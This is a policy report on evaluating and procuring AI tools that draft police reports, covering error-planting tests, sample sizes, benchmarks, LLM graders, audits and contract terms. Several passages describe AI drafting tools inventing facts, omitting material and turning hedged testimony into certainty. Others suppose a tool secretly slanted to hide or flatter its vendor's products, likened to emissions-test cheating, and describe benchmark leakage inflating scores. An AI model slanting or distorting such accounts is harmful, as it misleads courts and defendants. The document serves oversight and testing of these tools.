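### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to correct the errors. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The memo does not report what share of the errors they caught. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-written text, so trained officers might do better.

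When a police force plants errors in statements to test whether reviewers catch them, omissions need the most care. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally. If an interviewee expresses the same doubt twice in a statement and the tester deletes it only once, a reviewer who raises no objection may not have missed anything, because the doubt is still there.

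Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 real errors in the same reports, the reports contained an estimated 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real errors, so about ten remain. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Plausible errors that nobody thought to imitate would make the estimate too low.

### How many reports a test needs

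Suppose that a tool passes a test without a single material error. If the true share of reports with such an error is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper limit. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a force needs about 3,000 faultless reports.

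If the assessors do find errors, the test has to be larger:

| Reports found with a material error | 95% upper limit | Reports needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Testers have to fix the number of reports in advance or use a plan that accounts for checking the results more than once. Adding reports until the result looks good gives the tool extra chances to pass.

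The calculation also assumes that assessors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the test needs 3,750 reports with no errors found, instead of 3,000. The reports also have to come from different incidents. Running 30 recordings through the tool 100 times each produces 3,000 drafts and shows how much the output varies, but it tests only 30 situations.

Results for small groups are much less certain. If 150 of the 3,000 recordings are of people with a strong Newcastle accent and the assessors find no errors in those reports, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is 3/150, or 2%. That is 20 times the limit for the whole test. A force that serves Newcastle should include many more such recordings, even if the overall sample no longer matches the national population.

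If two assessors each spent an hour on every report, 3,000 reports would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. That is too much for most forces but reasonable for PoliceAI, which has around 50 employees, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time*.

### What "beyond reasonable doubt" could mean

IBTimes UK reports that Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, demands accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt", but it gives no figure. English judges tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt and don't give them a percentage either.

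The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Some people take this ratio to mean that a conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 91%. That would be an absurd standard for software, because it would allow a material error in one of every 11 signed statements.

The size of the test is best worked out from the case file. Suppose that a prosecution relies on ten documents written with the tool, and that errors in them are independent. If 1% of such documents contain a material error, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1%. A prosecutor who wants to be 99% sure that the whole file is free of material errors needs a rate of about 1 in 1,000 signed documents. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, the test must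 check about 3,000 signed documents and find no material errors. For 99% confidence, it must check about 4,600.

So Murray's phrase could reasonably mean that fewer than one in 1,000 signed documents contains a material error. No test described in this field so far comes close to showing that. But nobody knows whether officers working alone meet that standard either, so testers should first compare the tool with them.

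A tool that makes more material errors than unaided officers should fail the test, whatever its absolute error rate. A tool that makes fewer could be used for simple reports, but it should meet the stricter standard before it is used for statements that a court may read without hearing the witness. The comparison becomes impractical when both error rates are very low. A trial with separate groups would need about 23,500 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000.

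### What police benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets buyers compare models cheaply. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark based on Korean police manuals, with 75 questions about what an officer should do in various situations. Without access to the manuals, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude scored between 2.69 and 3.06 out of 5 overall, while answers taken from the manuals scored 3.88.

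The models' writing was almost as readable as the manuals' but scored far lower for factual accuracy, at 2.60 to 2.98 against 4.15. An officer who judges advice by how well it reads could therefore be misled. Newer models, or the same models with access to the manuals, would probably do better.

But the benchmark tests only procedural advice. The models never received a recording or wrote a witness statement, so a model could get every question right and still turn "might have pushed me" into "pushed me". The answers also depend on Korean law, although Lee and colleagues designed the method so that police elsewhere can substitute their own laws.

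Calder and colleagues found no agreed benchmarks for police use of language models. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that many did not validly measure what they were supposed to. A published benchmark can also leak into a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without making it better at the task. The best benchmark for police drafting would be secret, with some public examples so that vendors know what to expect.

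### Who should run the tests

In a policy brief published in May 2026 by the research project PROBabLE Futures, Ogbonna and colleagues make 20 recommendations. They recommend that live testing begin with less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting, and move on to sexual offences only later. PoliceAI should set benchmarks and timetables for continuous evaluation, and help forces share anonymised or artificial test data. Evaluators should check whether officers really make the final decision, and people from affected communities, such as survivors of gender-based violence, should take part.

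The brief also warns against treating time savings as proof of success, since officers may be faster because they accept whatever the tool writes. It suggests that saving no time may mean officers are thinking carefully, but it could also mean the tool is no good. Evaluators can tell which is true only by counting errors, and the brief does not set an acceptable error rate.

A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US government do more of the testing. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice, would fund a standard test method. Department staff would apply it to every new product and major update and send the results to all 18,000 law enforcement agencies. The proposal is based on an existing federal programme that tests facial recognition software. Each agency would still introduce its chosen tool in phases, perhaps starting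 with traffic incidents and a few officers who are comfortable with the technology.

Central testing would save departments from repeating each other's work, but local tests are still necessary. The Carnegie Mellon team found that error rates varied between products and between types of report, and a department can't learn from a national average how its own officers edit.

In Britain, the Northumbria researchers recommend independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition. The campaign group Liberty, in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, wants independent testing to be compulsory and systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory to be banned. Existing evaluation falls well short of this. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* reports that most forces' internal assessments of these tools suggest productivity gains, but says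 more robust evaluation is needed. That project, due to finish in April 2026, aimed to develop standard measures for later studies.

### When one model grades another

Since people take so long to check reports, vendors and forces will want a second language model to do it. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works on medical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and had a model score each note against the transcript. They tried eight versions of the grader and recorded how often each one gave the faulty copy the lower score (guessing would give 50%).

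The graders were right 79% to 94% of the time about added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time about omissions, which leave no sentence to check. When told to look for missing information, the grader flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones.

Results improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 500 of 10,000 police reports lacked a material fact and the first version performed equally well on them, it would flag 123 of the 500 and miss 377. It would also wrongly flag about 257 sound reports.

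Police reports differ from medical notes, and the eight basic graders ran on settings that gave the model no room to reason before answering, so a better grader may already exist. But if that grader and the drafting tool both read the same machine transcript, an error in the transcript would affect both. For example, if the transcript omits "not" from "I did not push her", the grader will find that the false confession in the draft matches the transcript.

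Another difficulty is that a model's scores may not match those of human experts. In the Korean study, the model's scores on the five measures the researchers kept correlated with police experts' scores at only 0.32 to 0.56. A force can reasonably use a second model to choose which reports a person should check first, but it should not use one to certify that a tool is safe. People should also check a random sample of the reports that the model passed.

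### After an update

A test result applies to one version of the tool, including its speech recognition, language model, hidden instructions and settings. If the vendor changes any of these, the force should run the old and new versions on the same recordings before officers get the update.

Suppose that, in 1,000 recordings, the new version of a tool corrects 12 faulty drafts but introduces a material error into four that were sound. The new version looks better, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 8% of the time. Someone should also read the four new errors, because if all of them are invented threats, the new version may be worse than the old one.

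After a small change to the tool, testing it on a few hundred recordings might be enough to rule out a serious failure, but a new language model needs the full test. The force should replace some of the recordings each time, or the vendor may gradually adapt the product to them. Officers need retesting too, because they may check the drafts less carefully once the drafts improve.

### Sampling and reporting errors in live use

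No test before launch can include every kind of incident, so checks have to continue afterwards. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police in Boulder tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video, and police in Oklahoma City tried comparing AI-generated reports with those written by officers.

A force should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool. Suppose the accepted rate is 1 faulty report in 1,000, and an auditor checks 200 random signed reports a month against the recordings. At that rate, the auditor would find an average of 0.2 faulty reports a month. Two or more would turn up by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so two is a reasonable trigger for a pause. If the true rate rises to 1 in 100, the auditor has about a 59% chance of finding at least two in a given month. A slower decline would take longer to detect, so the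 auditor should also keep a running total.

A random sample will contain few incidents that are rare but serious, so the auditor should check extra reports on cases such as sexual offences and police use of force. The auditor should keep those results separate from the results of the random sample.

Officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and witnesses need a simple way to report errors. Each error report should identify the recording, the draft, the signed text and the software version, and say whether anybody caught the error before it affected a decision. A national body could then warn every force that uses the same version. If the fault might have affected other cases, those forces should find the police reports drafted with that version, check them against the recordings and tell the defence about any material errors.

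The number of reported errors is a poor measure of safety, because a force that encourages reporting will seem to have more errors. Officers who fear that reporting an error will count against them may correct the draft without telling anyone, and the next force will then have to discover the same fault.

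## What purchasing rules should require

A national body can trace a fault from one police force to another only if it can get the software's logs and version numbers, which the vendor controls. A force is in the best position to demand them before it signs a contract, when it also has to decide whether to sign at all.

### The case against buying

The ACLU argued in 2024 that police should not let language models draft reports. Stanley's paper makes the case roughly as follows:

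1. Drafts can contain invented facts, transcription errors and slanted wording, and officers will not catch them all.
2. The officer's memory and the recording are separate sources of evidence. A draft made from the recording reduces them to one.
3. Defendants and the public can't inspect the hidden instructions behind the text.
4. Having to write down the reasons for a search reminds officers of the limits on their power. Approving a draft does not.
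5. Nobody has shown that the tools save time.

The experiments on officers' checking support the first premise, but that premise doesn't settle the matter, because officers who write their own reports make mistakes too. The fifth premise is consistent with the randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire.

The second premise is the most persuasive. Stanley points out that a draft can also give an officer a justification after the fact. Suppose Officer Reed searches Lee on a hunch, and the camera records a passer-by saying "He's got a knife", which Reed didn't hear. If the draft includes the remark and Reed signs it, the report contains a good reason for the search that played no part in Reed's decision. Comparing the draft with the recording would not expose this, because the passer-by did say it.

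A contract can address much of the third premise. Stanley worries that a vendor could secretly instruct its model never to portray an officer as violating the Constitution. There is no evidence that any vendor has done so, but a buyer can ask to read the instructions.

The fourth premise, from the law professor Andrew Ferguson, is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. A department can require officers to record their reasons before they see a draft, although no contract term can make them think about the law. This requirement would also address much of the second premise.

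The ACLU's argument is strong against software that writes the narrative before the officer has given an account, but weaker against other uses. Stanley suggests one in which officers dictate what happened, software transcribes and lightly tidies it, and the police keep the audio. The tidying could still change "toward" to "into", but anyone could hear on the recording which word Reed had used. A department that mainly wants to reduce officers' typing should try this first.

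### King County's refusal

On 25 September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police in the Seattle area that it would not accept reports produced with AI, according to a memo that the technology news site GeekWire obtained. The office called the technology "one we are not ready to accept" in the memo. EFF welcomed the decision and read it as a refusal "for now".

The office restated the policy in June 2025 for Fair and Just Prosecution, which describes it as the first prosecutor's office in the country to publicly announce such a refusal. The office hoped that the reports would become reliable "in the near future". It does not appear to have announced any change since, so the refusal probably still stands.

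King County's two main reasons were that a busy officer could easily miss an error and would then have no way to prove it was an oversight and not a lie. Axon's option to keep the original draft partly addresses the second. If that draft already named an officer who was never at the scene, it would show that the reporting officer didn't invent the detail. The first reason still applies as much as it did in 2024.

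Other prosecutors have taken different approaches. Mary Moriarty, the county attorney in Hennepin County, Minnesota, raised concerns with local police, who assured her they would not use AI for reports. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the prosecutor's office has circulated proposed wording for AI-use notices after a court commissioner found too little information about AI's role in two cases, one of them a domestic violence arrest, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). A notice is easier for police to accept than a ban, so they may be more honest about using AI, but it doesn't make the report more accurate.

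### Would officers use chatbots anyway?

The main argument against a ban is that officers will use AI anyway, and that a tested tool with a log is safer than ChatGPT on a phone. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), for example, describes an August 2024 complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information. The department had cautioned officers about unsecured tools but had no AI policy.

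A department needs a rule on officers' use of language models whether or not it buys a tool. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours controlled use, thinks unapproved use is inevitable unless departments prohibit it and make sure officers know. It also wants departments that buy a tool to prohibit public chatbots. Buying a tool would reduce unapproved use only if officers who had it stopped using the unapproved ones, and nobody has published evidence on whether they do.

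A better argument for controlled use is that a total ban would prevent anyone from learning whether the tools can be made safe. Some officers with dyslexia might benefit a great deal, and a tool could make fewer errors than unaided officers. But only some departments need to run trials. The rest lose little by waiting, since the best evidence so far shows no time saved.

A department that wants to buy should therefore start with a trial on closed or minor cases, with no commitment to continue. Police in Essex told their Data Ethics Committee in June 2026 that they were not locked into a contract for Draft One and were looking at other providers. They also reported that Axon had raised its transcription accuracy from 70% to 93% during their tests. The minutes do not define accuracy, but the improvement suggests that a vendor will fix problems for a customer that can still leave.

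A buyer can also ask for summaries as bullet points with timestamps instead of a polished narrative. Participants who tried video summaries in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe preferred this format. One said, "You'd rather have the points than an essay." An officer can check each point against the recording and still has to write the narrative. This probably saves less time than a generated narrative, but it leaves more of the thinking to the officer.

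### What binds American buyers

No federal statute specifically covers AI-written police reports. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos to federal agencies, one on using AI and one on buying it.

The first memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, train its operators, monitor it and provide human oversight. They must stop using a system that fails these requirements unless an official grants a waiver. Under the memorandum on buying, agencies should avoid depending on a single vendor and make sure they can move their data elsewhere. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent, and contracts should require notice before a vendor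 adds new AI features.

It is unclear whether a report-drafting tool counts as high-impact. A report can lead to an arrest or a charge, but an agency could argue that the decision is based on the officer's signed account, not the model's output. More importantly, the memoranda do not bind state and local police, who write most police reports, though a city can copy their terms into its own contracts.

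California law requires police to keep the first AI draft and a basic log, and Utah law requires an AI policy and a notice. Elsewhere, a local department can usually buy a drafting tool under its ordinary purchasing rules, which its lawyers probably wrote for equipment such as cars and radios.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists in Annex III. The list includes police software that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, works like a lie detector, evaluates the reliability of evidence or profiles people during an investigation. It does not include software that drafts reports.

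The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give no example of software that drafts police reports. Software that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone appears not to count as high-risk, provided it draws no conclusions about truthfulness. The guidelines also exclude case management and other purely administrative tasks from the high-risk list. A tool that helps police judge a witness's credibility by checking statements for consistency appears to count as high-risk.

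A tool that only turns a recording into a report is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it restates evidence without evaluating it. Leaving material out of a summary can fairly be described as evaluating evidence, but that reading stretches the Act's wording.

ADA, the tool that Hertfordshire police tried, drafted a witness statement and a risk assessment from the same call. The Commission's draft classifies software as high-risk if it uses victims' statements to determine the level of risk in domestic violence cases. A European force that bought a similar product might therefore have to meet the strict duties for the risk assessment but not for the witness statement, even though a court is more likely to rely on the statement.

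The Act's duties would help. A high-risk system must automatically record events in a log, and its design must let people oversee it properly and stay aware of automation bias. The police force must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the force has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator. But the Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, unless other law requires longer. In the invented case in which Reed forgets the incident, the trial takes place after 18 months, so the logs could be gone by then.

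These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

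The guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be legally binding, though ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* calls the draft the main reference available for interpreting the rules. A European force that buys a drafting tool now should write the high-risk duties into its contract, regardless of the final text.

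Data protection law already gives European forces some of what they need. Under a 2016 directive on police data, a vendor that processes personal data for the police must have a contract that limits the vendor to following police instructions and requires it to delete or return the data when its services end. The directive also requires logs of who consulted or disclosed personal data. These logs would show that Reed opened a file, but not necessarily what the model wrote.

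### Police guidance and PoliceAI in Britain

The AI Act does not bind British police, but the Data Protection Act 2018 contains similar rules on vendors and logs. Most rules written specifically for police AI are guidance. In 2023, chief constables endorsed principles that call for AI to be lawful, transparent, explainable, accountable and robust. The College of Policing tells forces to test tools on their own data. Neither gives a defendant an obvious remedy if a force buys a tool that keeps no drafts.

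The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires a public body to set at least three performance indicators for a contract worth more than £5 million, and to publish the supplier's performance against them at least once a year. A police force could make the rate of material errors one of these indicators. Many single-force contracts will fall below that threshold, but a national contract could easily exceed it.

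PoliceAI is the obvious body to write standard terms. Ogbonna and colleagues propose that it set design standards requiring vendors to build in "deliberate frictions", features that slow officers down enough to think. They also propose that it specify which officers should use the tools and what meaningful oversight requires. PoliceAI should apply the same terms to its own case-file tools as to commercial products.

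### A vendor's interest in the story

A vendor whose AI writes police reports might distort how those reports present its other products. Stanley gave a precedent for this worry in August 2026. Vigilant Solutions, which made automatic licence-plate readers, had used a training slideshow that recommended leaving the readers out of police reports where possible. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells plate readers, cameras, face recognition and an AI product that writes police reports.

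Such an omission can matter to a defendant. Suppose American police stop Lee in a car because a plate reader, a type of device Axon also sells, misread one digit. If the only explanation in the report is that officers "located the vehicle", his lawyer may never learn that a misread plate led to the stop.

Stanley doubts that any company is manipulating its drafts yet. The slideshow advised officers and did not involve a language model. But Stanley compares the situation to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cheated on them. A vendor could slant its drafts just as quietly by adding a single line to the hidden instructions. The slant could also be unintentional, because a model trained on reports that rarely mention plate readers may learn to omit them.

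A buyer can test whether a drafting tool favors its vendor's products by changing only the brand name in transcripts where officers mention a plate reader or a Taser. The tool fails if its drafts omit the vendor's products more often or describe them more favorably. The test should include recordings from live use that the vendor did not know anyone would examine.

This test would miss a bias in favour of all Tasers or all plate readers, whatever the brand. A simple form can help. The officer ticks every technology that contributed to the stop, search or arrest, without input from the software. An officer can still hide the use of a plate reader by leaving its box empty, but the software would not have caused the omission.

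### When the software learns from officers' edits

A tool can also pick up a slant from its customers. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a feature in development for Draft One that learns an agency's preferred style from officers' edits. A model compares each draft with the finished report and writes rules describing the edits. A second step merges similar rules. Axon keeps only the rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's draft-report pairs, and Draft One applies them to future drafts.

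To protect privacy, Axon instructs the model to leave out personal information, deletes the intermediate material within six hours and does not review the reports themselves. The 60% threshold should remove names and other details specific to one case, but it would probably also block most rules about rare events such as the use of force.

The threshold does not remove a bad habit that most officers share. Suppose supervisors dislike hedging, so officers routinely delete "appeared to" and "I think" from their drafts. The software could learn "write direct statements" as a rule of style. If Anna said that a man "might have pushed me", the software would then be more likely to write "he pushed her" in the report. Axon intends the rules to cover only style and formatting, but changing "might have pushed" to "pushed" also changes the evidence.

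The feature should reduce the number of edits, as intended. But officers with fewer reasons to change the text may read it less closely. The feature also makes a draft harder to reproduce, because an expert who reruns the software needs the rules that applied on the day the draft was generated.

An agency can withdraw by email from Axon's review of its rules, but Draft One will keep applying the rules until an administrator separately turns the feature off. An agency that wants the feature should approve each rule before it takes effect and keep dated copies. It should reject any rule that affects certainty, blame, consent or force.

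### Ten terms for a contract

The terms below address failures that have happened or that a buyer can reasonably foresee. No law or official guidance covered in the preceding sections requires the terms marked "Proposal" for police drafting tools.

| Contract term | Failure it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exportable logs: the agency can list every AI-assisted report, with its recording, notes, settings and edits | Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list theirs | Basic log is law in California; a New York bill would add inputs and edits |
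| Retained drafts: the software saves every version an officer sees | Draft One originally discarded them | First draft is law in California; police in England and Wales must keep draft statements that differ from the final one |
| Notice of changes to the model, instructions or learned rules | ADA's developers introduced new errors while fixing old ones | Guidance for US federal agencies covers new AI features |
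| Access for independent and defence experts | A vendor's employee may be the only person who can explain a draft | Proposal |
| Limits on reuse of data | Victims' words could become training material | Law in the EU, the UK and California, where "system refinement" is an exception |
| Published error reports | Each force has to discover the same fault for itself | Proposal |
| Excluded case types | Agencies switched off Draft One's default blocks | Proposal; some vendors offer it as a setting |
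| Right to suspend use without paying | A force may keep a faulty tool because it has paid for it | Suspending a risky high-risk system becomes an EU duty in December 2027; the payment term is a proposal |
| Records that survive the vendor's closure | Logs could disappear before a trial or appeal | California's duty to keep records falls on the agency; the contract term is a proposal |
| Declared interests: the vendor lists its other products and any instructions about them | A draft could hide or flatter the vendor's own equipment | Proposal |

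Some of these requirements need careful wording. If the contract only promises "logs", the vendor can decide what goes into them, so the contract should name each item. The agency should also try exporting 100 reports before it makes the first payment. A customer who asked for a list would have found many of Draft One's early problems in an afternoon.

Vendors will resist giving experts access, because competitors could learn their instructions. A court can order an expert to keep the instructions confidential, as courts often do with trade secrets. The contract should require the vendor to cooperate with such an order and charge the defence no more than the cost of providing access. It should also let prosecutors give the defence the tool's accuracy record. Fair and Just Prosecution warns that defendants may claim a right to this record under *Brady*, while vendors treat it as their property.

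The block on serious cases should be hard to remove. Axon's executives said in 2024 that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies using Draft One used it for all incidents. A contract could require the police chief to give a written, public reason before the vendor lifts the block. The vendor should also prevent officers from bypassing the block by changing a felony to a misdemeanour and requesting another draft.

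The right to suspend use of a tool has to include the right to suspend payment. When the head of PoliceAI told several forces in June 2026 to stop using AI for court statements, any force without that right could have been left paying for software it was not allowed to use. The problem is worse if the drafting tool is sold in a package with body cameras and evidence storage, because a department can't switch those off. The department should insist on a separate price for the drafting tool.

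The agency should receive copies of the records every month, in a format that it can open without the vendor's software. A promise to hand them over after the vendor closes may be useless if the company is bankrupt and has dismissed its engineers. Keeping the model itself is harder because many vendors license their language model from another company, which may retire the version that wrote a draft long before the trial. The vendor can't deposit a model that it doesn't own, so the contract should at least require warning before a version is retired. The agency could then arrange any tests that pending cases need.

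Limits on data should apply to every subcontractor, including the company that supplies the model. The ACLU (2026) warned in June that police reliance on technology companies could give those companies unfettered access to sensitive information. A general permission to "improve the service" can cover almost any use of the data, so the vendor should have to ask the agency's permission for each new use, and the agency should be able to refuse without losing the product.

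These terms will raise the price, and some vendors may refuse them. A buyer that can't get all ten should still not buy unless the contract includes the drafts, the logs and the right to suspend. Nobody can tell what the software did without the drafts and logs, and a buyer that finds a problem may be unable to act on it without the right to suspend.

Payment can also depend on results. The Federation of American Scientists reports that vendors including Truleo and Axon have claimed time savings of 80% to 90%. A department could ask for a refund if its own records show no saving after six months. But this gives the vendor and the department a reason to want officers to work quickly, so the refund should also be due if the error rate is too high.

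### Departments that cannot audit alone

A police department with ten officers has no procurement lawyer, and Axon has little reason to rewrite its contract for such a small customer. The department also writes too few reports to learn much from its own checks. If it audits 50 AI-assisted reports in a year and finds no material errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of reports audited.

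If 40 such departments each audit 50 reports by the same method and find no errors in the 2,000 reports, the upper limit on the group's error rate falls to 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At half an hour per report, the audit takes each department 25 hours a year. Because the pooled figure is an average, it could conceal a high error rate in one careless department, so the group should look separately at any member whose officers sign drafts unusually fast.

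The same departments should buy together. A state could negotiate one contract with all ten terms and let any local agency join it. The state would test the software, receive notice of changes and publish the errors, while each department would still be responsible for its officers' checks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that state procurement officials put federal recommendations on AI into their purchasing guides, which would help states that don't want to run a contract.

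Prosecutors can act without waiting for either. One county office may handle cases from dozens of police departments and can set the same conditions for all of them. It could accept an AI-assisted report only if the AI draft, the log and the recording come with it. This would be less strict than King County's refusal to accept such reports, but much stricter than requiring a notice. A department of ten officers could then require its vendor to meet those conditions before it buys. Until a small department has such a contract, its officers can dictate their reports and keep the audio.
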